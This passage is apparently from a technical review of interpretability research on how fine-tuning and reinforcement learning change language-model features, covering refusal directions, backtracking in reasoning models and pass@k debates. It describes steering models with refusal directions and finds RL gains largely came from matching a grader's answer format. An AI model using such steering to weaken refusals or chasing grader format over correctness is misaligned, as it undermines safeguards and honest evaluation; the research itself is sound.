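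The fitting method probably added to the remainder too. A refusal direction is computed by subtracting the average activation on harmless requests, so features that fire more on those requests contribute to it with a negative sign. Mayne and colleagues studied a similar direction, for an AI system's willingness to accept correction, in the chat version of Gemma 2 2B. Of the latents that fired on either kind of prompt, 51% fired more strongly on the prompts whose average activation is subtracted. Galichin and colleagues considered only latents that fire more on harmful requests and gave them only positive weights, so their fit left out all the features that contribute negatively. *SAEs are highly dataset dependent* allowed weights of either sign, and the third most important latent in its conversation dictionary fires at the end of harmless instructions.

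For both reasons, 74% probably overestimates how much of the refusal direction is new. The direction could still contain new features, but this experiment can't identify them.

### Refusal in base models

In *Base LLMs refuse too* (2024), Kissane and colleagues gave three base models 100 harmful requests, and the models refused 48% of them on average, compared with 90% for their chat versions. In Gemma 2 9B and Qwen 1.5 0.5B, the refusals often read like a chatbot's. Adding the chat model's refusal direction to these base models made them refuse more often, including on harmless requests. Kissane and colleagues concluded that chat training had strengthened a refusal mechanism that the base models already had.

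These base models may have picked up refusal from chatbot text in their training data. Both came out after ChatGPT, whose replies had by then spread across the web, and readers of the post pointed out that Qwen's developers included instruction data in the pretraining of the next Qwen version. The third model, LLaMA 1 7B, was trained on text that predates ChatGPT. It refused about half the requests, but bluntly, and steering it with its own refusal direction often produced replies saying that it didn't understand or couldn't help. Its refusal direction also transferred less well to and from its chat version. One of the post's authors also tested Pythia 12B, which has older training data too, and found that it refused 13% of harmful requests. When the prompt first described a polite and helpful assistant, it refused all of them, though often by saying it was unable to help. Pretraining on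 ordinary text therefore seems enough to produce some form of refusal, but perhaps not the principled refusals of a modern chat model.

Du, Li and colleagues (2025), in *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion about the refusal direction. They computed it separately in the base and chat versions of several models, including the same Gemma and Qwen models, and found that it had changed. In Llama 3.1 8B, the similarity between the two directions was very low. Adding its own direction made the chat version refuse all the harmless requests, while adding the base model's direction made it refuse only 8%.

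The method doesn't always find a difference between base and chat models. When Du and colleagues used it to compute a direction separating true statements from false ones, the direction hardly differed between the two. A classifier built from the base model's truth direction recognised true statements in the chat model about as accurately as one built from the chat model's own direction. By contrast, Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026) found in *Beyond Shallow Alignment* that each of three post-training methods moved the refusal direction away from the base model's in all three models tested.

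Even so, a refusal direction can rotate without fine-tuning creating a new feature. Suppose the base and chat versions of a model have the same two perpendicular features, "harmful topic" and "decline". In the base model, a harmful request raises "harmful topic" by 1 and "decline" by only 0.2, because the model often complies. In the chat model, it still raises "harmful topic" by 1 but raises "decline" by 3. The refusal directions are then $(1, 0.2)$ and $(1, 3)$, and their cosine similarity is about 0.5, although the only change is how strongly harmful requests activate "decline".

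This example would also explain why transfer works better in one direction. In it, the chat model's refusal direction consists mostly of "decline", so adding it to the base model produces refusals. The base model's direction consists mostly of "harmful topic". If the chat model connects the topic to "decline" in earlier layers, adding the base direction after that point will have little effect. The explanation fits less well with another result from Du and colleagues. In a different version of Llama, trained only by supervised fine-tuning, the base direction produced refusals to 85% of harmless requests. How far fine-tuning turns the direction seems to depend on the training recipe.

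### What a base dictionary cannot describe

The main objection to this evidence is that a dictionary trained on the base model can represent changes only with latents learned from that model. Suppose chat training creates a feature for "the user is probably a child". The base dictionary has no latent for it, so it will approximate the new direction with the closest old latents, perhaps ones for school and parents, and leave the rest as error. A researcher would then see old latents firing on new inputs, as they also would if existing features had drifted. In either case, one would expect a low intersection ratio and a moderate explained ratio.

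New features would have raised the dictionary's error, which grew by only 2 to 3 percentage points after fine-tuning. This is good evidence that fine-tuning did not replace the base model's features wholesale, but much weaker evidence that it did not add a smaller number. A new feature that made up a fifth of the activation's variance on one token in a thousand would add only 0.02 points, so a hundred such features could account for an increase of 2 points. The total error may also be weak evidence about a particular behaviour. In the Qwen experiment, the web dictionary explained 75% of the variance on conversations and the conversation dictionary 81%, yet they differed greatly in how well they captured refusal.

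Some of the same researchers later weakened this reply further. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) built artificial activations from 3,200 known features, most of them rare, and trained four kinds of sparse autoencoder on them. All four explained about 71% of the variance, but three recovered only 7–9% of the features, almost all of them common. The fourth, the kind used in the feature drift study, recovered 43%.

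They also trained dictionaries on Gemma 2 2B while keeping the dictionaries' directions close to their random starting values. These explained 79% of the variance in the model's activations, compared with 85% for ordinary dictionaries. So a dictionary trained on the base model could reconstruct a chat model's activations fairly well even if many of its latents did not match the chat model's features.

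A second reply is to compare the base dictionary with one trained on the chat model. When Galichin and colleagues did this, the chat dictionaries explained about 9 points more variance, despite having learned from a quarter as many tokens. They evidently had useful latents that the base dictionaries lacked, which seems to count against feature drift. But they had also learned from chat text instead of web text. Changing the text alone had lowered the variance explained by the base dictionaries by about 5 points, so the text probably accounts for much of the gap. Training a dictionary on the base model's activations on conversations would separate the two causes. In Kissane and colleagues' Mistral experiment, where both dictionaries learned from web text, the chat dictionary was still 8 points better on the chat model. The model therefore matters too, though the extra variance could come from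 rotated old features as well as from new ones.

Du and colleagues found signs of new representations without using a dictionary. They took pairs of statements, one true and one false, such as two statements placing different cities in France. While a model judged the false statement, they replaced its activations at one point with those from the true statement and checked whether its answer moved towards "true". Activations from the base model almost always had this effect in the chat model, but replacements from chat to base often failed. They conclude that the chat model kept the old representations of facts and developed additional ones. The replacements might also have failed because an old representation had merely rotated and the base model's later layers could not use it. A dictionary trained only on the base model would describe either change as a different selection of old latents.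 To give a new feature its own latent, researchers have to include the fine-tuned model in the dictionary's training. They can train on both models at once, as Minder and colleagues do, or pool activations from several checkpoints.

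## Existing directions put to a new use: backtracking in reasoning models

Counting active latents can show which directions a model uses, but not what its later layers do with them. Fine-tuning repurposes a direction when it leaves the direction roughly the same but changes its effect. A well-studied case comes from reasoning models, which are fine-tuned to write out a long chain of reasoning, or trace, before answering.

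These traces often contain backtracking, in which the model stops, reconsiders a step or a candidate answer, and tries another approach, usually after writing "Wait". *Internal states before wait modulate reasoning patterns* (Troitskii, Pal and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model looking for three prime numbers that add up to 100. After finding 2, 19 and 79, the model wrote "Wait" and checked whether three primes could work without the 2.

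### A direction that works in only one of the two models

Ward, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models*, studied the base model Llama 3.1 8B and a reasoning model made from it by distillation, or fine-tuning on text written by a stronger model, in this case DeepSeek's R1. They had the distilled model write reasoning traces for 300 prompts and used GPT-4o to label the backtracking sentences.

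They then ran the base model over the same traces and recorded its residual stream at layer 10 of 32. For each backtracking sentence, they took a window of five tokens starting 12 tokens before it, which usually covers the beginning of the previous sentence. To get the direction, they averaged the activations over these windows and subtracted the corresponding average for the traces in general. They computed a second direction in the same way from the distilled model's activations. The two directions had a cosine similarity of 0.74, so each accounts for about 55% of the other's squared length.

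Adding either direction to the distilled model made it backtrack much more, and the base model's direction worked about as well as the distilled model's own. Adding either one to the base model had no such effect.

Ward and colleagues measured backtracking roughly, as the share of words that were "wait" or "hmm". Without steering, GPT-4o judged 63% of the sentences flagged this way to be backtracking. Under the strongest steering it judged 48% to be, so some of the extra "Wait"s may not mark actual backtracking. The researchers themselves judged about 83% of flagged sentences to be backtracking.

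A direction could produce those words trivially, by directly raising the output score of "Wait". To check this, the researchers multiplied the direction $v$ by the unembedding matrix $W_U$, which converts the final residual stream into a score for every token. The base model's layer-10 direction did not significantly boost tokens containing "wait" or "but" in $W_U v$. Directions from later layers did, but they steered the model less well. The layer-10 direction must therefore work through the layers that follow.

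Ward and colleagues also tried adding the average activation, adding random noise, scaling up the activations, and adding directions computed from sentences that made deductions or set up the problem. All of these produced far fewer "Wait"s than the backtracking direction, so not every strong disturbance has the same effect. Random noise did produce some, which suggests that the distilled model is easily made to hesitate.

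### An old direction with a new reader

This result counts against both simple answers. If fine-tuning had only amplified an existing backtracking feature, adding enough of the direction should have made the base model backtrack too. If it had built the whole mechanism from scratch, the base model's activations should not have yielded a direction that triggers it. In the earlier notation, $\phi_i$ is largely old, while the readout $r_i$, or whatever later layers do with its output, has changed.

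Another possible explanation is that fine-tuning only made "Wait" a more likely word to begin with, and the later layers respond to the direction equally in both models. A count of words can't exclude this. Suppose the direction multiplies the odds of "Wait" by 50 in both models. If the distilled model starts at a probability of 1%, it rises to about a third. If the base model starts at one in 100,000, it rises to one in 2,000, which would hardly show up in the count. Comparing the change in log-odds in the two models would distinguish this explanation from repurposing.

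Ward and colleagues also derived the base model's direction while it read the distilled model's traces, rather than text it had written itself. The direction may therefore represent something about those traces that the base model never uses when writing its own solutions. They tested whether it represents something like uncertainty, but the results were inconclusive.

Evidence from another model family suggests that base models can sometimes backtrack without fine-tuning. In *From Emergence to Control*, Zhu, Jiang and colleagues (2025) found that a small Qwen2.5 base model reconsidered its reasoning in 0.6% of cases on a set of competition mathematics problems. In one case it wrote "Reconsider", a word that Ward and colleagues' measure would have missed. When Zhu and colleagues gave the model a distilled model's reasoning trace, cut off just before a "wait", it reconsidered in 18.6% of cases.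 Some of that increase may come from imitating the trace's style.

They also computed a self-reflection direction $v$ and amplified whatever amount of it the model's activations already contained:

$$\hat h = h + \alpha\, v\,\langle h, v\rangle$$

In the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5, this doubled the length of answers and raised accuracy on the same problems from 45% to 57%. That looks more like amplification than repurposing, although longer and better answers are only indirect evidence of more reflection. Zhu and colleagues report a similar gain for Llama 3.1 8B, but they used the Instruct version, which had already been post-trained. Their result therefore doesn't contradict the one on the Llama base model.

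### Where the change might be

To find which components read the direction, a researcher could replace the distilled model's components with the base model's one at a time, steer with the same direction, and see which replacement stops the response. The researcher could then check whether fine-tuning turned the inputs of those components towards the direction.

Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing*, ran a similar experiment on a different pair of models, Qwen2.5-Math-7B and the model distilled from it. They first replaced all the distilled model's MLPs with the base model's, keeping the distilled model's fine-tuned attention. The resulting model's answers were short and almost never showed hesitation, so the changes to attention were not enough by themselves to produce hesitation or long answers.

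They then trained a small sparse network alongside each base MLP to supply what fine-tuning had added:

$$\mathrm{MLP}_{\mathrm{base}}(x) + T(x) \approx \mathrm{MLP}_{\mathrm{distilled}}(x)$$

The added networks $T$ contained about 229,000 units across 28 layers, and each unit represents a piece of computation that the base MLPs did not perform. Hu and colleagues traced which units contributed to a "Wait" that the model wrote after correctly working out that an answer was 70. Most of the contribution came from units that directly promote hesitation words. Their input came mainly from the base model's representations, and some came from units that fire on the prompt's formatting. Very little came from the number 70, and no unit seemed to check the answer or express doubt.

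Interventions supported this account. Removing 5,623 units of these two kinds, 2.4% of the total, cut "wait" from 5.5 to 0.5 per 1,000 tokens and more than halved the length of responses. Accuracy held on three of four benchmarks and fell from 26% to 20% on the fourth. Adding only these units to the model with base MLPs raised the rate of "wait" from near zero to 8.2, more than changing 50,000 random units did. The researchers had chosen most of the units because they promote hesitation words, so the drop in "wait" after removing them is unsurprising. The result of adding them is more informative, because the hesitation units alone raised the rate to only 1.5, and reaching 8.2 also required the formatting units.

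Hu and colleagues take their findings as support for repurposing. But Ward co-wrote both papers, and Hu and colleagues' paper does not test whether the new units read the layer-10 direction. The units also receive the output of fine-tuned attention, so some of what looks like an old representation may be old information that attention now moves to a new place.

There is less evidence on the Llama pair itself. Troitskii and colleagues trained a crosscoder on the two models at layer 15, five layers after the point where Ward and colleagues steered. They ranked its 32,768 latents by how much each raised or lowered the probability of "wait", and examined the top and bottom 50. Many of these latents were shared by both models, but some appeared only in the distilled one, especially among those that suppress "wait". We would expect this if layers 11 to 15 had begun to compute something new from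 old input. Troitskii and colleagues advise caution about this classification, since a standard crosscoder can make a shared latent look exclusive to one model. *The Tell-Tale Norm* (2026) suggests looking at even later layers, because R1-distilled Llama models often do not clearly separate reasoning from other text until the last few layers.

The behavior that follows the word "Wait" seems to predate fine-tuning. *Inherited, Not Invented* (2026) inserted either "Wait," or a neutral "Next," into reasoning traces. Qwen2.5-32B, a base model that never writes "Wait," on its own, produced text that a language-model judge classified as a revision 36 percentage points more often after "Wait," than after "Next,". But "Wait," changed no more of the values in the working than "Next," did. The base model could already write as if it were reconsidering, whether or not anything needed correcting.

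### Knowing how and learning when

Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025) make a related but broader claim in *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*. They argue that base models already have most of the mechanisms of reasoning, such as checking a result or setting a subgoal, and that reasoning training mainly teaches them when to use each one.

They tested this with a hybrid in which the base model, its weights unchanged, generates the text and a reasoning model determines when to steer it. They sorted the reasoning model's sentences into about 15 kinds of step. For each kind, they used gradient descent to find a vector that made the base model more likely to produce the reasoning model's sentences. They also trained one general "bias" vector for the overall style of a reasoning trace. When the hybrid runs, the reasoning model processes the text so far, a classifier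 on its activations picks the kind of step due next, and the hybrid adds the matching vector to the base model's activations.

On competition mathematics, Qwen2.5-32B scored 63.4%, the hybrid 84.4%, and QwQ-32B, a reasoning model trained with reinforcement learning, 86.4%. The hybrid recovered 91% of the gap between the other two while steering 12% of tokens. With Ward and colleagues' Llama pair, it recovered only 3.5%, raising the score from 27.8% to 29.6%, compared with 79.8% for the distilled model. With two larger distilled models, of 14 and 32 billion parameters, it recovered 58% and 57%. On easier school mathematics, it recovered 56% of the gap for the Llama pair.

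Even in the strongest result, with QwQ-32B, only part of the gain came from timing. The bias vector alone, a general push towards writing like a reasoning model, raised the score to 76.8%, accounting for 13.4 of the 21 points gained. Choosing the kind of step at random gave 77.8%, and choosing it correctly added another 6.6 points.

The reasoning model may also have helped with more than timing. At each steered token, the hybrid tries several steering strengths and keeps the token to which the reasoning model assigns the highest probability. Venhoff and colleagues correctly argue that 15 vectors hold too little information to supply the answers to hundreds of problems, but the repeated choices also carry information. With eight settings, each choice could convey up to three bits, so 120 choices in a trace of 1,000 tokens could convey up to 360 bits, more than enough for a numerical answer.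 The published ablations vary the vectors and their timing, and do not rule out that the choices helped supply the answers.

The vectors are weaker evidence of reuse than Ward and colleagues' direction. Gradient descent optimized them to make the base model write certain sentences, so the base model may never produce them on its own. They do show that the base model's later layers can turn some directions into reasoning steps. A base model may therefore backtrack when pushed along one direction but not when pushed along another that makes its fine-tuned version backtrack.

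### Several directions, and larger models

Ward and colleagues suggest that their direction is one of several signals that the model combines. It was present through much of the distilled model's traces, including places where no backtracking followed, and absent before some sentences that did backtrack. Steering with it induced backtracking at moderate strengths but not small ones.

Work on larger models supports this. In *On the Interplay between Backtracking and Latent Confidence Directions in Reasoning Models*, Cheng, Sodagar and colleagues (2026) studied three reasoning models with 32 billion parameters. Whenever a model proposed an answer, they asked it to rate its confidence from 0 to 9, then computed a direction from the difference between high and low ratings. Subtracting this direction from Olmo 3's activations raised the probability that the next word would be one such as "Wait"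 or "But" by 36 percentage points, and adding it lowered that probability by 22 points. A direction computed from the difference between final answers and answers the model went on to question had a similar overall effect. The two directions were almost perpendicular, with an average cosine similarity of 0.03 in the layers where the confidence direction worked best.

Ward and colleagues' direction may thus plausibly represent low confidence, but these experiments do not establish this because they used other models and a different method. Cheng and colleagues extend the finding that several directions control backtracking to larger models, but they also steered only reasoning models. They did not test whether base models have those directions but do not backtrack in response to them. The evidence for that difference between base and reasoning models still comes mainly from one 8-billion-parameter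 pair.

The pair also comes from distillation rather than reinforcement learning. The student was trained to copy every "Wait" in R1's traces, whether or not hesitating helped, so training could attach the word to any convenient signal. Distillation could also teach the student much besides backtracking. When Hu and colleagues had a language model classify a sample of their added units, only 8.6% seemed related to reasoning behaviour and 37% to technical subjects such as mathematics and code. This may partly explain why Venhoff and colleagues' hybrid recovered less of the gap on competition mathematics for distilled models than for QwQ-32B.

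Cheng and colleagues found a hint that reinforcement learning and distillation connect the confidence direction to behavior differently. In the Olmo and Qwen models, whose training included reinforcement learning, activations further along the direction correlated with settling on an answer (0.49 and 0.64). In the distilled model this correlation was zero, although the direction still tracked the probability of a backtracking word. The three models have different histories, so the training method may not be the cause. Measuring and steering along the same direction at successive checkpoints, from the base model onwards, would show when later layers begin to respond to it.

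## Reinforcement learning and the line between eliciting and adding an ability

The distilled models in the backtracking experiments copied a teacher's reasoning. In reinforcement learning, a model learns only from its own answers, so it is less clear where anything new could come from. Most of the debate about this concerns abilities, meaning the problems a model can solve. It is easy to mistake for a debate about features, but a model can gain a new ability without gaining a new feature, and vice versa.

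Suppose a base model has one feature for "this problem involves a rate" and another that triggers division, but the first never activates the second. Training that connects them gives the model a new ability without creating a new feature. Training might also create a feature that marks where the final answer begins, which nothing in the base model represented. If the model could already solve the same problems, this feature adds no ability, although it may raise the model's score from a grader that looks for answers in a fixed place.

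### Counting what a model can solve in k attempts

The debate is about reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks each final answer. To find out whether this training adds abilities, researchers let a model try each problem many times. Pass@k is the probability that at least one of $k$ attempts is correct, averaged over a set of problems. If a model solves a given problem with probability $p$ on each independent attempt, then for that problem

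$$\text{pass@}k = 1-(1-p)^k$$

When $p$, the chance that a single attempt is correct, is 2%, pass@1 is 2% but pass@256 is over 99%. In what researchers call sharpening, training that raises $p$ to 80% makes the model's first answer correct far more often but leaves pass@256 almost unchanged.

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared models before and after reinforcement learning on mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. The trained models solved more problems with one attempt ($k=1$), but the base models overtook them with tens or hundreds of attempts. On one mathematics benchmark, a 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9% more of the problems than its trained version at $k=128$. On two competition problems, the base model also assigned the trained model's answers probabilities as high as those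 of its own more likely answers. Yue and colleagues concluded that the base model sets the limit on what this training can achieve. By contrast, a model distilled from DeepSeek's R1 solved more problems than its base model at every $k$ tested.

Lucky guesses could inflate the base model's score, because faulty reasoning sometimes leads to the right answer. To check this, the researchers read the reasoning behind correct answers to the 25 school mathematics problems that the base model solved less than 5% of the time. For 24 of them, at least one correct answer had valid reasoning.

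No finite number of failed attempts can show that a model is unable to solve a problem, because it might solve it only rarely. A model that solves a problem once in a thousand attempts has a 77% chance of failing 256 times in a row. A language model also normally gives every string of tokens some probability above zero. The claim that training cannot reach solutions outside the base model's range is therefore either trivially true, because nothing is outside that range, or dependent on the probability chosen as the cut-off.

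### Where the dispute stands

The best-known evidence that reinforcement learning can add abilities comes from ProRL, a 2025 project that ran the training for much longer than usual. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), a survey, reports that the model's abilities kept expanding on some difficult programming tasks and unfamiliar problems but plateaued on others.

Later experiments by Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, help explain why pass@256 often falls. Once a model solves a problem in one of eight attempts, its pass@256 on that problem is already practically 1. More training on the problem cannot raise that score, but it continues to narrow the range of solutions the model produces. In their run on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the last 15 of 20 passes through the data raised pass@1 from 37.3%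 to 37.7% and cut pass@256 from 75.2% to 70.6%. Some problems that the base model had failed in all 256 attempts became solvable early in training, but the model stopped solving a larger number of others. Training only on problems with no success in eight attempts raised pass@256 above the base model's on difficult benchmarks. A drop in pass@256 can therefore hide real gains, though the base model may already have had a success rate of one in a thousand on some of the newly solved problems.

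Many training recipes get nothing from such problems. GRPO, a common algorithm, samples a group of answers to each problem and scores each answer relative to the others:

$$\hat A_i = \frac{r_i-\bar r}{\sigma_r+\epsilon}$$

Here $r_i$ is the reward for answer $i$, $\bar r$ and $\sigma_r$ are the group's mean and standard deviation, and $\epsilon$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. If every answer fails, every $r_i$ equals the mean, every $\hat A_i$ is zero, and the rewards have no effect on the weights. In *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) avoided this by first fine-tuning on a teacher's worked solutions to about 20 problems near or just beyond the model's limit. They then ran reinforcement learning, and repeated the cycle three times. Across five models, average pass@256 rose 9.8 points over the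 starting models, whereas plain reinforcement learning lowered it by 0.5 points.

However, a model may not need to succeed at every case during training. *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (2026) studied models that had learned from a corpus of games in which an agent usually uses a key and occasionally has to switch to a hammer. When switches made up 1 in 23 decisions in the corpus, 9 of 10 reinforcement learning runs with small groups taught the model to switch when it should. When switches were rarer, training strengthened the habit of using the key. But in one run, the model never tried the hammer under one of the rules for switching, and its probability of switching under that rule still rose by 93 percentage points. Practice under the other rules evidently carried over, as one would expect if the model used some of the same features to represent the different rules.

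By the second half of 2026 the disagreement had narrowed. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) distinguishes preserving rare solutions, sharpening reliable ones and discovering new ones, and classes ordinary reinforcement learning as sharpening. The survey attributes many of the conflicting results to differences in how well the base model already suited the task. There is good evidence that short, plain runs mostly sharpen reliable solutions, but not that reinforcement learning can only do that. None of these experiments identifies the internal change. A success rate could rise from 0.1% to 50% because an old feature fires more strongly, because two old features become connected, or because training creates a new feature.

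### One dictionary for every checkpoint

To test whether reinforcement learning elicits an ability or adds one, Du, Tang and colleagues (2026) developed a method called Fixed-SAE Track in *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*. Their main model was Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, which had already been through post-training, so the comparison starts from a chat model, not a strict base model. They trained it on mathematics with GRPO and rewarded an answer only if the number was correct and appeared inside a required answer tag or box. They saved a checkpoint every 50 steps from step 0 to step 600, for a total of 13.

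They then recorded the residual stream at layer 27 of 28, at the last token of each prompt, for every checkpoint. They pooled these vectors, rescaled them with one shared mean and scale, and trained a single sparse autoencoder on them, with 12,288 latents of which 32 are active at a time. They froze the autoencoder, ran each checkpoint's activations through it, and computed how much each latent's average activation changed between the first checkpoint and the last.

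Separately trained dictionaries number their latents arbitrarily, so latent 500 at step 0 does not correspond to latent 500 at step 600. A single dictionary trained only on the starting model avoids this problem but can miss features that appear later. The pooled dictionary also avoids it, and because it is trained on later activations too, it can give a new feature its own latent, which would be inactive at step 0 and active by step 600.

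That pattern would not prove that the feature was new. An old feature that rotated could also produce it, with one latent fading as another appears. A weak feature can also look absent at the start, because the autoencoder sets all but the 32 strongest latents to zero. Counting the latents that went from silent to active would still be the natural first check, but Du and colleagues mainly report changes in average activation and do not give that count.

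### Which latents moved

Most of the change was in about ten latents, and about 86% of the total amplification occurred in the first 50 steps. The overlap between the sets of latents active in the starting and trained models fell gradually from 1 (identical sets) to 0.72, where 0 would mean none shared. With separate dictionaries for five layers, the largest change in any latent grew from 0.013 at layer 6 to 0.060 at layer 27. These figures are informative only for comparing layers, because the paper lists changes as large as 0.47 for its main layer-27 dictionary.

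The latents that became more active fire on paragraph breaks, the beginnings of new steps and the edges of mathematical notation, while those that became less active fire on the things a problem mentions, units and connecting phrases. Du and colleagues describe this as a change in formatting, not content, which fits most of these latents. But the latent that rose most in their main run fires on arithmetic operators, and more plus and times signs could mean that the model is writing out more of its calculation.

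The same kinds of latent rose in models of 3 and 7 billion parameters, but the individual latents that rose depended a good deal on the training algorithm. The lists of most amplified latents under GRPO and REINFORCE, an older method, had an overlap score of only 0.28, compared with 0.61 for the lists of most suppressed latents.

The reward required a wrapper and a correct number, so it is not obvious why paragraph breaks also spread. In Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), Teun van der Weij and colleagues introduce a framework for measuring the training pressures that make a trait more common. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) shows one such pressure in a simulation with 512 prompts and 16 possible actions for each, where traits that happened to correlate with reward became more common. Paragraph breaks may have spread this way if answers laid out in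 steps were more often correct. Du and colleagues found latents for paragraph breaks whose activity closely followed the reward, with a correlation of 0.93 in one case, but two quantities that both climb steadily over 13 checkpoints will correlate even if neither affects the other.

### What steering restored

To test whether these latents cause the improvement, Du and colleagues added the directions of the amplified latents to the starting model's residual stream at layer 27, at several strengths $\alpha$. They measured strict accuracy, which, like the reward, requires the correct number inside the wrapper, and lenient accuracy, which accepts the correct number in any format. They also counted how often the model produced a wrapper.

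| Model | Strict accuracy | Lenient accuracy | Answers with a wrapper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 0.050 | 0.275 | 0.092 |
| Steered, $\alpha=5$ | 0.075 | 0.250 | 0.317 |
| Steered, $\alpha=10$ | 0.192 | 0.333 | 0.600 |
| Steered, $\alpha=15$ | 0.117 | 0.200 | 0.467 |
| Steered, $\alpha=20$ | 0.000 | 0.008 | 0.033 |
| After reinforcement learning | 0.175 | 0.308 | 0.533 |

The rates and their confidence intervals are consistent with a test of 120 problems. If the test was that size, the starting model got 6 right under strict grading, the steered model 23 and the trained model 21. Under lenient grading they got 33, 40 and 37, and differences that small could be noise. Steering in random directions did not produce a similar peak.

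Strict accuracy is roughly lenient accuracy multiplied by the share of answers with a wrapper, so the two causes can be separated. If training had changed only the wrappers, strict accuracy would have risen from about $0.275\times0.092=0.025$ to $0.275\times0.533=0.147$. If it had changed only lenient accuracy, strict accuracy would have risen to $0.308\times0.092=0.028$. With both changes, the product is 0.164, so wrappers alone account for nearly nine-tenths of the gain. Steering reproduced the gain from wrappers. In one of the paper's examples, the starting model correctly gets 7 but leaves off the tag, while the trained model does essentially the same arithmetic and adds the tag.

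According to the paper's abstract, steering "recovers around 80% of RL's performance gain", but none of the paper's tables show where that figure comes from. In the steering table, steering recovered $0.142/0.125$, or 114%, of the gain in strict accuracy. The ratio for lenient accuracy is about 175%, but it is based on small gains of seven problems for steering and four for RL. The word "performance" would also mislead a reader who took it to mean mathematical reasoning, because the gain that steering reproduced consists mostly of wrappers.

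A direction added at layer 27 acts almost directly on the choice of the next token, because at most one layer comes after it. Steering there is well suited to making a model write a tag or start a new paragraph, but it could hardly restore a calculation in the middle layers if training had improved one.

Two other results from the paper support elicitation more directly. Du and colleagues found 29 school mathematics problems that Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B got wrong before training, when it always chose the most likely token, but right afterwards. The untrained model solved all 29 in 64 sampled attempts. A few worked examples in the prompt also raised a base model's score on school mathematics from 0.396 to 0.748, close to the 0.760 reached with reinforcement learning. On a harder benchmark, prompting achieved much less of the gain from training. The examples raised the score from 0.360 to 0.452,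 while training raised it to 0.614.

### Signs of more than formatting

The same paper has evidence that longer training improves reasoning. The main run had seemed to level off, but Du and colleagues traced this to a schedule that reduced the learning rate to almost zero. After they continued training for 2,000 steps at a constant rate, lenient accuracy was 0.408, up from 0.300 at the start, and 98% of answers had a wrapper. The starting point appears to be the model before any reinforcement learning, since only 11% of its answers had a wrapper, so the gain covers the short and long runs together.

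If this test also had 120 problems, the number of correct answers rose from 36 to 49, which is suggestive but could be due to chance. Format can also still affect the score under lenient grading. When an answer has no wrapper, the grader takes the last number in the text, which might come from a remark about units or a check of the working. A model that always marks its answer avoids such errors, which may explain some of the gain.

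Du and colleagues also looked for latents involved in reasoning. They selected a small set that met four conditions, including that the latents were active when the untrained model wrote one of its rare correct solutions and that they were amplified on several mathematics benchmarks. Removing this set from the trained model cut lenient accuracy from 0.358 to 0.242 on school mathematics and from 0.208 to 0.117 on harder problems. Removing a comparable set of formatting latents changed accuracy by less than 0.01. Removing the arithmetic latents had almost no effect on general knowledge or logical deduction. Without them, the model still wrote orderly solutions but got the numbers wrong.

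Forcing the same latents on in the starting model did not give it the trained model's ability. Accuracy rose by 0.06 at the best setting, while reinforcement learning had raised it by about 0.34. Some of that 0.34 may come from better formatting, since it is several times the gain from short training under lenient scoring. Du and colleagues observed that these latents stay active throughout a solution in the trained model but fade in the starting model, and they conclude that arithmetic depends on a state the model has to maintain as it writes. A simpler explanation is that the latents carry the results of calculations in earlier layers. Removing them would then destroy those results, but switching them on at a fixed strength would not supply any.

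On either account, the model seems to have gained some ability through features it already had. But this experiment could hardly have shown anything else, because the researchers used only latents that were active in the untrained model's correct solutions, which excluded any feature that training had created from scratch.

### What a late-layer dictionary can miss

Bangera and Gupta (2026), in *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind*, reached a similar conclusion without using a dictionary. They followed a 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model through 13 checkpoints of reinforcement learning, planted arithmetic errors in its solutions, and trained a new probe at each checkpoint to detect them. The probes' scores stayed between 0.80 and 0.84 for the main type of error, where 0.5 is chance. A classifier could tell early checkpoints from late ones with a score of 0.93 when given activations at the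 final answer, but did little better than chance when given activations at the reasoning steps. This makes a large change in how the model represents those steps unlikely.

But their first checkpoint is at step 200. If the OLMo model changed as early as Du and colleagues' Qwen model did, most of the change was over before the measurements began. Pass@256 rose from 94.5% to 96.9%, or three more of their 128 problems, and the model had little room to improve further. They also retrained the probe each time, so it measures whether information about errors is available, not whether the model has started to use it.

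Cai, Cao and colleagues (2026) found in *On Predictability of Reinforcement Learning Dynamics for Large Language Models* that the largest rank-one component of the weight update recovers over 99% of the improvement in reasoning, which suggests that the change is compact. But a model like Qwen2.5-1.5B has 28 layers with seven large weight matrices in each, so even one output direction per matrix adds up to 196 directions, any of which could be new.

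Fixed-SAE Track could easily miss a few new features. Its dictionary leaves 52% of the variance unexplained in the starting model and 54% in the trained one. Du and colleagues rightly take the small increase as a sign that the dictionary still works after training, but a feature rarely needed for either half of the training pool could sit in the unexplained part at every checkpoint. The dictionary also learned from the last token of each prompt, before the model had written anything, so its training data would lack any feature that arises only in the middle of a long solution. The latents' labels come from generated text, which the dictionary did not learn to reconstruct.

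The causal evidence comes from the smallest model, since the ablations were inconclusive at 3 and 7 billion parameters. Six hundred steps of training on mathematics is also a mild test compared with the long runs on which claims of expanded ability are based. Du and colleagues announce a more decisive experiment, a synthetic benchmark in which they know the target features by construction and can check whether reinforcement learning creates them, but they report no results from it.

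## Features found only in the fine-tuned model

*Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing* (Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues, 2024) introduced the crosscoder, the usual tool for training one dictionary on both the base and fine-tuned models. A latent whose direction for the base model has almost no length is a candidate for a new feature. The first crosscoders produced thousands of candidates, but later work traced many such candidates to the training penalty.

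### One latent, two directions

The researchers run both models on the same text and record their activation vectors, $h^{\mathrm{base}}$ and $h^{\mathrm{chat}}$, at the same layer. The encoder reads the two vectors together and computes a single activation for each latent $j$:

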